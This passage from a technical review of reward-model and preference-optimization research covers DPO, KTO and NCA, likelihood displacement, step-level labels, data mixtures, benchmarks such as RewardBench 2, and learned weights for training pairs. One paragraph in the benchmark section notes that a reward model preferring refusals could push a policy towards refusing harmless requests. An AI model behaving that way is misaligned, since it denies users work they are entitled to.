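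Yuan and colleagues tested the loss by removing each of its parts and training their 7-billion-parameter reward model without it. These versions all used the same mixture of UltraInteract, UltraFeedback and a little safety data. Separately, dropping the general data lowered even the reasoning score. The first two columns below are categories of RewardBench, and the last two come from AutoJ, a set of human preferences.

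| Training loss | Reasoning | Hard chat | AutoJ, mathematics | AutoJ, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 87.0 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Bradley–Terry only | 77.5 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 65.0 |
| Added terms only | 84.2 | 58.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

The fall from 87.0 to 77.5 is the main evidence that the added terms help. The researchers also conclude that the Bradley–Terry part helps with chat, because removing it cut the hard-chat score from 65.3 to 58.5. But removing the added terms cut that score almost as much, so they help with chat too. On AutoJ, the model trained with the full loss did worst overall, and the model trained without the Bradley–Terry part did best in mathematics.

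The differences also shrink when the reward model chooses among real answers. Choosing from 16 answers per problem by a small Mistral model, the full reward model scored 17.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 16.9% without the added terms and 17.1% without the Bradley–Terry part. HelpSteer3 notes that RewardBench's mathematics pairs can be told apart by layout, so a gain of almost ten points on those pairs may overstate the improvement in judging reasoning.

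### DPO, KTO and NCA on the same pairs

The idea for the added terms came from an experiment on the policy. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on the correct attempts, mixed with general conversations to preserve instruction following. They then trained it further on the pairs from UltraInteract and UltraFeedback with three methods. DPO widens the gap between the log-ratios of the two responses, while the other two methods treat each response separately.

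*Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived from a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, needs no pairs. Each answer only has to carry the label "desirable" or "undesirable". Write u for the log-ratio of an answer, as in DPO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss in full:

desirable answer: loss = λ × (1 − σ(β × (u − z)))

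undesirable answer: loss = λ × (1 − σ(β × (z − u)))

The reference point z is based on how far the policy has moved overall from the starting model, and the weight λ can differ between desirable and undesirable answers. A desirable answer lowers the loss only when its probability rises relative to z.

*Noise contrastive alignment* (NCA), from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, treats training as a guessing game about one answer at a time: did it come from the ideal policy or from the starting model? With r = β × u, the loss for a pair is:

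loss = −ln σ(r(chosen)) − ½ ln σ(−r(chosen)) − ½ ln σ(−r(rejected))

The first term raises the chosen answer's score more strongly than the second lowers it, while the rejected answer's score is only lowered.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and the rejected answer by 30. The gap between them widens, so the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. With λ = 1 and z = 0, the KTO loss on the chosen answer rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but the total for both answers falls from 1.00 to 0.78. The NCA loss rises from 1.39 to 1.49.

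The results for the 7-billion-parameter model follow. The average covers twelve tests of coding, mathematics, logic and instruction following. It excludes MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10.

| Training | Average | MATH | LeetCode | Multi-turn mathematics | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 46.5 | 32.6 | 20.0 | 28.4 | 7.15 |
| + DPO | 44.5 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 32.4 | 7.38 |
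| + KTO | 48.8 | 33.2 | 18.9 | 43.6 | 7.38 |
| + NCA | 48.1 | 34.2 | 14.4 | 38.7 | 7.38 |

DPO, KTO and NCA performed similarly in conversation, as the argument about relative preference predicts. DPO reduced reasoning performance, mostly in code, although none of the three methods improved on fine-tuning on LeetCode. With the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO failed because the scores fell towards minus infinity, while KTO raised the average from 57.1 to 58.4 and NCA raised it to 59.0.

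Yuan and colleagues then compared the implicit scores, r, that each trained 7-billion-parameter policy gave the chosen answers. These scores rose and stayed positive under KTO and NCA but fell below zero under DPO. At the end of training, they were highest under KTO and lowest under DPO, the same order as the benchmark averages. From this, Yuan and colleagues inferred that raising the absolute score of correct answers improves reasoning.

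This comparison covers only three methods, and they differ in more than this one respect. At 70 billion parameters, NCA overtook KTO. Chen and colleagues also found that NCA beat DPO in mathematics and coding, but this is not an independent check because Yuan and Cui also co-authored that paper.

### Why chosen answers lose probability

Later work confirms that DPO often makes the chosen answer less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect *likelihood displacement*. They reproduced it with one prompt and one-word answers, so it does not require long texts or conflicting examples. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Most of the notable gains went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No"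 fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

This happens because a language model picks a word by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for each word. The better the match, the more probable the word. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the chosen word "No" were (3, 1) and the rejected word "Never" were (3, 0), the difference would be (0, 1), and the match score of a third word at (0, 4) would rise four times as much as that of "No". When the two answers are more alike, the difference contains less of the chosen answer, so an unrelated word can benefit more.

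For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by adding up the model's internal states over each answer in a pair. Their score is the dot product of the two sums, minus the squared norm of the chosen answer's sum. In a safety experiment, removing high-scoring pairs prevented harm more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss.

Two solutions to the same mathematics problem may share most of their lines and differ in a single sign. This similarity is likely to cause displacement, in which the correct solution loses probability, although these experiments covered opinions, general instructions and refusals rather than mathematics. The loss would be harmful because right answers are scarce. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that probabilities sum to one, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, the probability must go to answers outside the dataset. Many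 of those answers are fine in conversation, but most are wrong in mathematics, an argument that *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats.

Once a chosen answer starts losing probability, it tends to keep losing it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, SquaredDPO, cut this share to 4.21%. It pulls an answer back towards its starting probability more strongly the further the answer has fallen. *DPO-Shift* (2025) instead multiplies the rejected answer's reward by a factor between 0 and 1, which weakens the downward push. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to DPO's implicit reward not being normalised, and adds a term to control it.

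### Does the lost probability explain the lost accuracy?

The best evidence that it does comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They then compared plain DPO with DPO plus a term that rewards the policy for giving the correct solution a high probability:

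loss = DPO loss − α × ln P(correct solution) / length

Plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, even though the probability of the correct solutions fell. With the extra term, their probability rose and accuracy reached 73.1%. Training the model only to imitate the correct solutions gave 65.2%, so the incorrect ones also helped. Three further rounds, each with new solutions from the latest model, brought accuracy to 81.6%.

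*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* contradicts the simple version of this explanation. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that could run Python code, using three rounds of DPO or KTO on the models' own attempts. They excluded the interpreter's output from the loss so that the models would not learn to predict text they don't write. DPO raised accuracy on MATH by 3.5 to 5.1 points. Averaged over MATH and GSM8K, DPO did at least as well as KTO with every model, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that KTO did better.

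They then added a likelihood term like the one Pang and colleagues used. As intended, it kept the average log-probability of the correct solutions higher, at −126 in the third round compared with −166 without it. But accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH.

A log-probability of −126 corresponds to about 1 in 10⁵⁵, and one of −166 to about 1 in 10⁷². The policy will never write that exact solution again in either case. Its accuracy depends on how likely it is to write any other correct solution, and the probability of one stored solution is only a rough guide to that.

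The two studies' results are compatible. When the Math Agents team fine-tuned a model for only 100 steps before DPO, the likelihood term helped, raising its GSM8K score from 57.8% to 61.0%. Pang and colleagues started from a general chat model with no such fine-tuning. The term seems to act as extra imitation training, which helps a model that hasn't yet learned the task but restricts one that has. The researchers suspect that in the latter case it makes the policy's answers too uniform.

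Training settings may explain much of DPO's poor result with UltraInteract. In the Math Agents experiments, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ destroyed the policy's reasoning within a few steps, while training on the policy's own attempts at 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked well. The suggested reason is that once the rejected answer becomes very improbable, its gradient far outweighs the chosen answer's, and training turns into unlearning. Yuan and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷, with attempts written by other models.

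They also set β to 0.1 for all three methods. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) varied β in small steps for three model families and found that Mistral-7B, the base of the smaller Eurus, did well on logic only in a narrow band near 0.01. For LLaMA-2-7B, a wider DPO margin was associated with worse performance on logic, with a correlation of −0.91 across the settings. Pollanen used different data and tests, and 0.1 was the best of three values for the Gemma model in the Math Agents study. But a comparison at one value of β can't show whether a difference in results comes from the method or from how well that value suits it.

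Other results also suggest that the probability a model assigns to good answers is an imperfect guide to its quality. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that raising the likelihood of better answers did not reliably improve win rates, though it did not measure reasoning. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a likelihood term largely kept the probability of chosen answers from falling, but the policy still lost capability on tasks outside the training target.

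Displacement can therefore damage reasoning, but it doesn't always, and reasoning can also be damaged without it. The claim that reasoning needs absolute scores has stronger support for reward models than for policies, because a right-or-wrong label contains absolute information that the Bradley–Terry loss discards. For policies, using fresh attempts and choosing settings carefully seem to matter at least as much as choosing between DPO and KTO.

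### Labels for single steps

Each preference pair in UltraInteract labels whole attempts rather than individual steps. If an attempt has six steps and the error is in the fourth, training penalizes the three correct steps before it as well. GPT-4's critique may identify the faulty step, but only in prose. Process reward models need a label for each step, and there are several ways to get these labels.

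The most direct way to label reasoning steps is to have people read each one. OpenAI did this in 2023 for PRM800K, a dataset of roughly 800,000 step labels on solutions to competition math problems. Annotators can mark a false statement even when the final answer is right, but they must be able to follow the mathematics.

Math-Shepherd, a method from the same year, estimates the labels using *rollouts*. A language model completes the solution several times from each step, and the label is based on how many completions reach the known answer. In the example above, suppose 6 of 8 completions succeed after the counts of 33 and 20, but only 1 of 8 succeeds after the line that adds them to get 53. The estimated value drops from 0.75 to 0.125, which marks that line as the likely mistake.

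This label means something different from a human label. Liu and colleagues distinguish the *correctness* of a step from its *value*, the chance that it leads to a correct final answer. A false step gets a high value if the model that completes the solution often corrects errors, and a true step gets a low value if the problem is too hard for that model. A process reward model trained on values therefore partly learns the abilities of the model that produced the rollouts.

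Rollouts also take a lot of computation. Labeling one 16-step solution with eight completions per step takes 128 completions. OmegaPRM, one of the methods in the survey, reduces this with a binary search for the first error. It tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, so it needs about four tests for 16 steps. The search relies on completions mostly succeeding before the error and failing after it.

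What counts as a reasoning step isn't always clear. Some methods score every token, others merge neighbouring steps, and one splits the text according to the model's confidence. Smaller steps make it easier to pinpoint errors, but larger ones are easier to label consistently.

An *implicit* process reward scores each step without step labels. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score that DPO implies, β times the log-ratio, is also a sum over tokens. Adding up the terms for the tokens in each step gives that step's score. If three steps score 0.4, 0.3 and −1.2, the total is −0.5 and the third step looks suspect. But the training loss constrains only the total, so scores of −1.2, 0.4 and 0.3 would fit the same label equally well and make the first step look suspect instead. Whether the step scores identify the real error depends on how the model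 generalises from many other answers.

### What has replaced the stored pairs

For problems whose answers can be checked reliably, verifiable rewards now do much of what UltraInteract's pairs were built to do. Training uses the known answer to score each new attempt directly, as in the StepFun models described earlier, instead of using it to decide which attempt in a pair is chosen. Incorrect attempts no longer need to be paired with correct ones, and the policy trains on its own attempts instead of GPT-4 Turbo's. The reward is also absolute from the start, since a correct answer earns 1 regardless of what it is compared with.

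Trees are still used mainly to sample solutions. UltraInteract starts a new branch after a complete failed attempt, while newer methods for building process reward data, including OmegaPRM and Tree-PLV, branch in the middle of a solution. Two such branches share every step up to the split, so a difference in how often they succeed is evidence about the step where they diverge. Branching mid-solution replaces much of the human labelling of steps, and it reuses the shared steps instead of sampling every solution from scratch. Final answers must still be checked, because the value estimates depend on those checks.

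Developers still use preference pairs for properties of reasoning that a correctness check ignores, such as length. *ChainPrune* (2026) examines pairs meant to cut redundant reasoning, in which the chosen solution is the shorter one. Accuracy declined under DPO and a variant called SimPO. The paper attributes this to the tendency of the probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions to move together.

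*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a more favourable case, in which DPO recovered half of the 20.5 points that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost on average across its benchmarks after fine-tuning on Cantonese. The average rose from 48.99 to 59.18. Much of this gain probably came from fixing runaway reasoning, because the share of responses that never finished their reasoning block fell from 24.4% to 11.6%. But the chosen response in each pair was always the longer one, and the pairs gave no credit for following the requested format. On a test of Hong Kong law, a larger model in the same project fell from 89.29 to 77.38 after DPO, as 29 of its 84 responses no longer began with the letter of an option.

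## Does adding data for one skill make a reward model worse at judging others?

A reward model learns from a *data mixture*, the set of datasets used in one training run and their proportions. Adding pairs for mathematics or safety shrinks the share of everything else. The model may also learn habits from the new pairs that are wrong elsewhere, such as preferring whichever answer has its result in a box. Published experiments suggest that adding data for one skill does lower scores in some other domains, but mostly by only two to five points out of 100. Training without suitable data for a domain lowers its score more, often by over ten points. But few researchers designed their experiments to answer this question, and the results depend heavily on what each benchmark measures.

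### Three benchmarks

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models. It collects pairs of responses from existing preference datasets in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt has two responses, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

Scores on RewardBench soon approached the maximum and became less informative. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench were not reliably better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

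*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test built from requests that people had sent to chatbots. It covers 37 kinds of ordinary request and 12 kinds of harmful request. Fourteen language models answered the requests. For each request, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have, then scored every answer on a five-point scale by how well it showed them. The researchers formed over 18,000 pairs from answers whose scores differed by less than 2.5 points, which leaves out the pairs where the better answer is most obvious.

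RMB also has a best-of-N test. To pass an item, a reward model must score one good answer above each of several worse ones. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o chose correctly in 81.5% of pairs but passed only 63.9% of the best-of-N items.

Because GPT-4 supplied the labels, RMB measures agreement with GPT-4. In a sample of 200 pairs, people agreed with GPT-4's choices 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. Human agreement was 89.1% on RewardBench's harmlessness pairs, but those pairs only compare a refusal with a harmful answer. RMB also includes pairs in which both responses are harmless and one handles the request better.

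*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for the original RewardBench. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased requests from chatbot users.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Prefer an accurate answer to three with errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Prefer the answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
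| Mathematics | 183 | Prefer the one correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer a proper refusal to three answers that comply |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer an answer to the question asked over three that miss it |
| Ties | 102 | Score all correct answers above all incorrect ones |

In the first five domains, the reward model must score the right answer highest out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The last domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It gives extra credit when the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones, because a good reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores.

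The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one precise-instruction prompt affects it three times as much as one focus prompt. Scores in the smaller domains are also less precise. A mathematics score of 70, based on 183 prompts, has a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for a safety score of 90.

### What an average hides

Reward models with the same average score can have different strengths. The first three rows below come from Malik and colleagues, and the last two from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

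| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
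| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, with reversed pairs | 86.5 | 87.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 83.9 |

INF-ORM-70B is an open reward model with 70 billion parameters, while Claude and Gemini are general language models prompted to act as judges. INF-ORM-70B averaged 76.5, but it scored 96.4 on safety and only 41.9 on precise instructions. If a developer used it to teach a policy to obey formatting rules, it would often reward the wrong answer, and the developer could not predict this from the average. Claude Opus 4 has the same average but scores 8.6 points higher on factuality and 6.9 points lower on safety.

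The two Skywork models had the highest averages in their developers' 2025 comparison, though later reward models may have overtaken them. Even the better of the two scored about 30 points lower on precise instructions than on safety.

The safety scores may also overstate how well reward models judge safety. Every safety item has one response that declines the request and three that comply with it, so a reward model that always preferred a refusal would get every item right, even if it could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This is an inference from the design, as Malik and colleagues don't report testing such a model. A score of 96.4 is therefore compatible with a strong general preference for refusals, which would push the policy towards *over-refusal*, refusing harmless requests. Detecting that preference would require items where the helpful answer is right and at least one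 of the wrong answers is a refusal.

### Did the reasoning data in Eurus cost anything?

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues claimed that using their UltraInteract data to improve a reward model's reasoning "does not sacrifice" its other abilities. They trained the Eurus reward model on about 460,000 pairs from UltraInteract, 340,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback and 3,000 safety pairs from UltraSafety. To see what each part contributed, they removed the safety data, then the general data as well, and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

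| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
| Without safety data | 96.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 81.7 | 78.0 |
| Without safety or general data | 95.1 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

The paper swaps the last two averages, listing them as 73.3 and 78.0, so removing the general data appears to have helped. The averages above follow from the four category scores.

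The safety pairs made up only about 0.4% of the mixture, yet removing them lowered the safety score by 13 points. Evidently, a small amount of data can matter a lot when no other dataset covers the same capability. Including the safety pairs lowered the hard chat score by at most 0.9 points.

The fall in reasoning from 87.0 to 81.7 is harder to explain, since pairs about harmful requests should teach little mathematics. The effect was much smaller on the human preferences in AutoJ. Without the safety data, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.1% in mathematics and from 67.5% to 66.7% in code, while the overall score rose from 64.5% to 65.7%. Yuan and colleagues give only one result for each mixture, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the fall on RewardBench.

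Removing the general data lowered the reasoning score by another 8.3 points, and accuracy on code in AutoJ also fell, from 66.7% to 55.8%. General conversations therefore seem to help a reward model judge reasoning. This may be because UltraInteract's pairs all follow a few fixed formats, while benchmark answers do not.

These results don't test the original claim, because every row includes the reasoning data. Testing it would require a model trained on UltraFeedback and UltraSafety alone. If that model judged chat and safety no better than the model trained on all the data, the claim would hold.

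The closest substitute is UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model that Cui and colleagues released before UltraInteract existed. It scored 96.1 on chat, 55.3 on hard chat, 45.8 on safety and 82.0 on reasoning. The version of Eurus without safety data did about as well on chat and reasoning, and much better on hard chat and safety. This comparison shows no sign that reasoning data did harm, but it's weak evidence because the two reward models have different base models and sizes.

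RMB tested Eurus independently. In the best-of-N test, Eurus passed 67.9% of the helpfulness items, the second-highest score among 19 models, but only 54.3% of the harmlessness items, a mid-ranking score. The small number of safety pairs in its training mixture could well explain this imbalance. However, the result does not show that reasoning data weakened Eurus's judgement of safety, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training as a reward model, showed an even larger gap, with 70.5% on helpfulness and 51.8% on harmlessness.

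### Two datasets, alone and together

Malik and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They trained 120 Bradley–Terry reward models, varying the base model, training settings and data. One dataset was the preference mixture for Tülu 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The mixture has 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o. The other dataset was an early Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets.

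For each of five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they published the best result with either dataset alone and with both. These are the averages over the five base models:

| Domain | Tülu only | Skywork only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Precise instructions | 36.1 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Mathematics | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| Focus | 73.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
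| Ties | 57.6 | 59.9 | 70.3 |
| Average | 64.2 | 66.6 | 70.3 |

Tülu's data was better for factuality, and Skywork's was better for safety and focus. With all five base models, training on both datasets gave a higher average score than training on either alone, beating the better single dataset by 1.5 to 8.8 points.

Some scores fall even though the average rises. If a developer added Tülu's data to the Skywork data, Focus would fall by 1.5 to 4.8 points with every base model, and Safety would fall by 2.4 to 4.4 points with four of the five. Factuality would rise by 10.4 to 16.2 points. Most developers would accept those losses for the gain in factuality, but one who needed the reward model mainly for safety might not.

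How to fix these losses depends on their cause. Skywork's pairs make up only 23% of the combined mixture, so the model may learn too little from them, and giving them more weight would then help. Or GPT-4o's labels may contradict Skywork's on some kinds of request, in which case giving one set more weight would weaken the effect of the other. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. However, Malik and colleagues found that using only part of each dataset lowered performance, which is evidence against balancing the mixture by discarding data.

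The individual differences also call for caution. Each score comes from the best of several runs, and the run with the best average may not have the best safety score. Three of the five base models are successive stages in the training of Tülu 3, so their results aren't independent confirmations. Much of the improvement in ties comes from one base model, Qwen 2.5, which scored 62.4 with Tülu's data, 56.0 with Skywork's and 87.6 with both.

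### How much depends on the base model

The choice between the two datasets made almost no difference to the average mathematics score. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the base model, noting that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat even their 70-billion-parameter reward models. This explanation is plausible because Qwen is strong at mathematics, but the best Qwen-based reward model scored 71.6, only three questions better than the best 70-billion-parameter model at 69.9. With Tülu's data alone, the Qwen-based model scored 64.5, hardly better than the 61.7 to 63.9 scored with other base models.

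Skywork's newer reward models support the explanation, at least for small models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained them all on the same 26 million pairs. In mathematics, the Qwen-based model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 71.6, higher than the Llama-based models with 1 billion (59.6) and 3 billion (69.4). At 8 billion parameters, the two families scored about the same, with 77.0 for Qwen and 77.6 for Llama.

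Model size affects scores in some domains far more than in others. Between the Qwen models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, scores rose by 5.4 points in mathematics, 9.6 in safety and 38.9 in ties. A weak score in one domain may therefore mean that the model is too small, and changing the data mixture would then help little.

A base model's earlier training also affects the reward model's balance across skills. In the Tülu 3 series, reward models built on the later training stages did better on factuality than the one built on the first stage, but about three points worse on safety and on focus. All of them used the same preference data, so a developer can change a reward model's balance by starting from a different stage, without changing the data mixture.

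### When every domain improves

Skywork-Reward-V2 shows that a reward model can get better at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness. On RMB's best-of-N test, Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model passed 60.5% of the helpfulness items and 56.8% of the harmlessness items. The new 8-billion-parameter model, also built on Llama 3.1, passed 82.3% and 82.8%. Every model in the new series, including the one with 0.6 billion parameters, beat the earlier model on both.

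RewardBench 2 shows the same pattern across more domains. Compared with the first Skywork model of that size, the new one gained 23.7 points on following precise instructions, 14.8 on mathematics and 14.7 on factuality. It also gained 7.1 on ties, 3.4 on safety and 2.2 on focus, where the old model had already scored above 90.

These results rule out a fixed trade-off between skills at this level of performance. They don't show that adding data for one skill is harmless, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues increased and cleaned the data for all skills at once. The results may not apply to a developer who can add only mathematics pairs.

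The scores on RMB may also overstate the improvement in judging what people want. The new model picks GPT-4's preferred answer from a whole group over 82% of the time, while people agreed with GPT-4 on only 75% to 78% of single pairs, so some of the improvement must come from learning preferences particular to GPT-4. The tests of mathematics and precise instructions in RewardBench 2 don't have this problem, since their answers are right or wrong regardless of who judges.

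### Learning how much each example should count

Instead of choosing proportions for whole datasets, a developer can give every preference pair its own weight. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, describe a way to learn these weights automatically. It needs a large, mixed training set and a small *target set* of trusted pairs from the domain that matters. The reward model trains on a weighted version of the usual loss:

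loss = w₁ × ℓ₁ + w₂ × ℓ₂ + … + wₙ × ℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the Bradley–Terry loss on pair i and wᵢ is its weight. In most of their experiments, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Every pair starts with a weight of 1. The researchers train the reward model for one segment, a tenth of a full training run.
2. They measure its loss on the target set.
3. They calculate how a small change in each pair's weight during that segment would have changed the target loss. This derivative, called a *metagradient*, requires differentiating through all the training steps in the segment.
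4. They raise the weights of pairs that would have lowered the target loss and reduce the weights of pairs that would have raised it. No weight can fall below zero.
5. They train on the next segment with the new weights. After ten segments, the reward model goes back to its starting parameters but the weights carry over, and the process begins again.

The derivative is easy to write down for a single step of ordinary gradient descent:

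change in target loss per unit of weight = −α × (gradient of the target loss · gradient of the pair's loss)

Here α is the learning rate and the dot stands for the dot product. Suppose the model has two parameters, α is 0.1 and the gradient of the target loss is (2, 1). A pair with the gradient (1, 3) has a dot product of 5 with the target gradient, so the derivative is −0.5 and giving the pair more weight would lower the target loss. A pair with the gradient (−1, 0) has a dot product of −2 and a derivative of 0.2, so giving it less weight would lower the loss. In some experiments, the researchers used only the sign of the derivative and changed each weight by 0.1. If both weights started at 1, the first would rise to 1.1 and the second would fall to 0.9.

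Looking only one step ahead works less well, because a pair's effect can depend on what the model learns later. In experiments, very short segments significantly harmed the results. Longer segments capture more of the effect but require more computation for each update of the weights.

### What the weights achieved

Driss and colleagues tested the method on 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Their target was a set of 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and code, labelled by specialists or by checking the answer. They started from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and tested it on another 6,796 pairs of the same kind.

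With equal weights, the test loss was 0.6631, barely better than the 0.693 that comes from guessing. Learned weights lowered it to 0.5572. Equivalently, the geometric mean probability the model assigned to the right choice rose from 51.5% to 57.3%. This is a clear improvement, but the reward model's scores still favor one response only weakly in most pairs.

Weighting pairs worked better than selecting the most useful ones and discarding the rest. In a comparison on the same votes, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best selection method. Keeping only the 10% of pairs that another method, TracIn, rated most useful raised the loss to 1.739, far worse than guessing. The chosen response was the shorter one in 80.6% of those pairs, compared with 40.3% of the full set. Selecting for scientific judgement had produced a dataset that could teach a preference for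 short answers, although the researchers did not establish that length caused the high loss.

A developer with a few thousand expert pairs could also add them to the training data. The researchers compared both uses of the pairs with a smaller set of votes. Reserving 250 expert pairs as the target and training on the others gave the best results at every budget, so learned weights are useful alongside expert data but don't replace it.

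The method also dealt with unreliable data. In one experiment, the researchers mixed in 10,000 votes that Arena suspected of coming from bots or hostile users. The weights of these votes fell during training, and in almost all cases the reward model recovered the performance it had lost. In another experiment, they added 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human votes. Gemini's labels agreed with human voters 68% of the time. The extra labels gave no improvement over the human votes alone when all the data had equal weight, but the combined data gave the best result when the weights were learned.

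Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so they need not be learned again for each larger model. To handle new data, the researchers trained a simple formula that calculates a pair's weight from numerical representations of its prompt and two responses. The formula has 4,609 parameters, regardless of the dataset's size. They fitted it on about 50,000 pairs, and it still helped when applied to a training set three times as large.

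### Does specialising cost other domains?

Driss and colleagues do not report how the reward models specialised for science and code performed on conversation, safety or any other domain, so it is unknown whether specialising made them worse there. There is good reason to expect that it did, because the procedure reduces the weight of any pair that does not help with the target, and the target loss does not measure performance in other domains.

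The method can also overfit within its own domain. With a target set of 3,000 difficult Arena prompts, the first few updates lowered the loss on both the target and the test pairs, but further updates lowered it only on the target. The researchers use a separate set of 100 pairs to decide when to stop.

In principle, a developer could protect other skills by including them in the target. The target can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so it could combine losses from mathematics, conversation and safety, or put extra emphasis on the worst of them. The researchers didn't try this, but they showed that the target can differ from the training loss by choosing weights so that the reward model would rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's voters. Across nine tests with chatbots left out of training, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Training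 the reward model directly on the ranking did worse than ordinary training.

Even with such a balanced target, someone would still have to decide how many points of safety are worth one point of mathematics. Once that balance is chosen, learned weights can be used to find the training pairs that serve it.

### From benchmark scores to better answers

A reward model's weaknesses matter only if they affect the answers users get. Malik and colleagues first examined best-of-N sampling. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The researchers then graded the selected answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning, conversation and instruction following.

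Reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose. Scores in individual domains also had some separate predictive value. A model's mathematics score was an especially good predictor of the quality of the mathematics and coding answers it chose, so a weakness in that domain affects the answers users get. Factuality had the highest overall correlation with answer quality, while focus and ties had lower ones.

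A developer can draw only limited conclusions from the 0.87 correlation. The 113 models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than it would be among a few strong candidates. Also, none of the seven tests covered safety, so the result is not evidence that a reward model with a higher safety score picks safer answers.

Benchmark scores predicted performance much less well when the researchers used the reward model to train a policy. They ran PPO on the same Tülu 3 model with 17 different reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to similar results, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO.

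Small losses in a reward model's judgement may still matter despite this plateau, because the plateau is in an average over nine tests, and an average can hide an imbalance in the policy just as it can in a reward model. Malik and colleagues did not examine whether a reward model that is weak in one domain produces a policy weak in the same domain.

Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. The largest drops occurred when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, such as when a reward model built on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama was used to train a Tülu policy. Both descend from the same original Llama model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause a drop. The drop persisted when the researchers changed the strength of the KL penalty.

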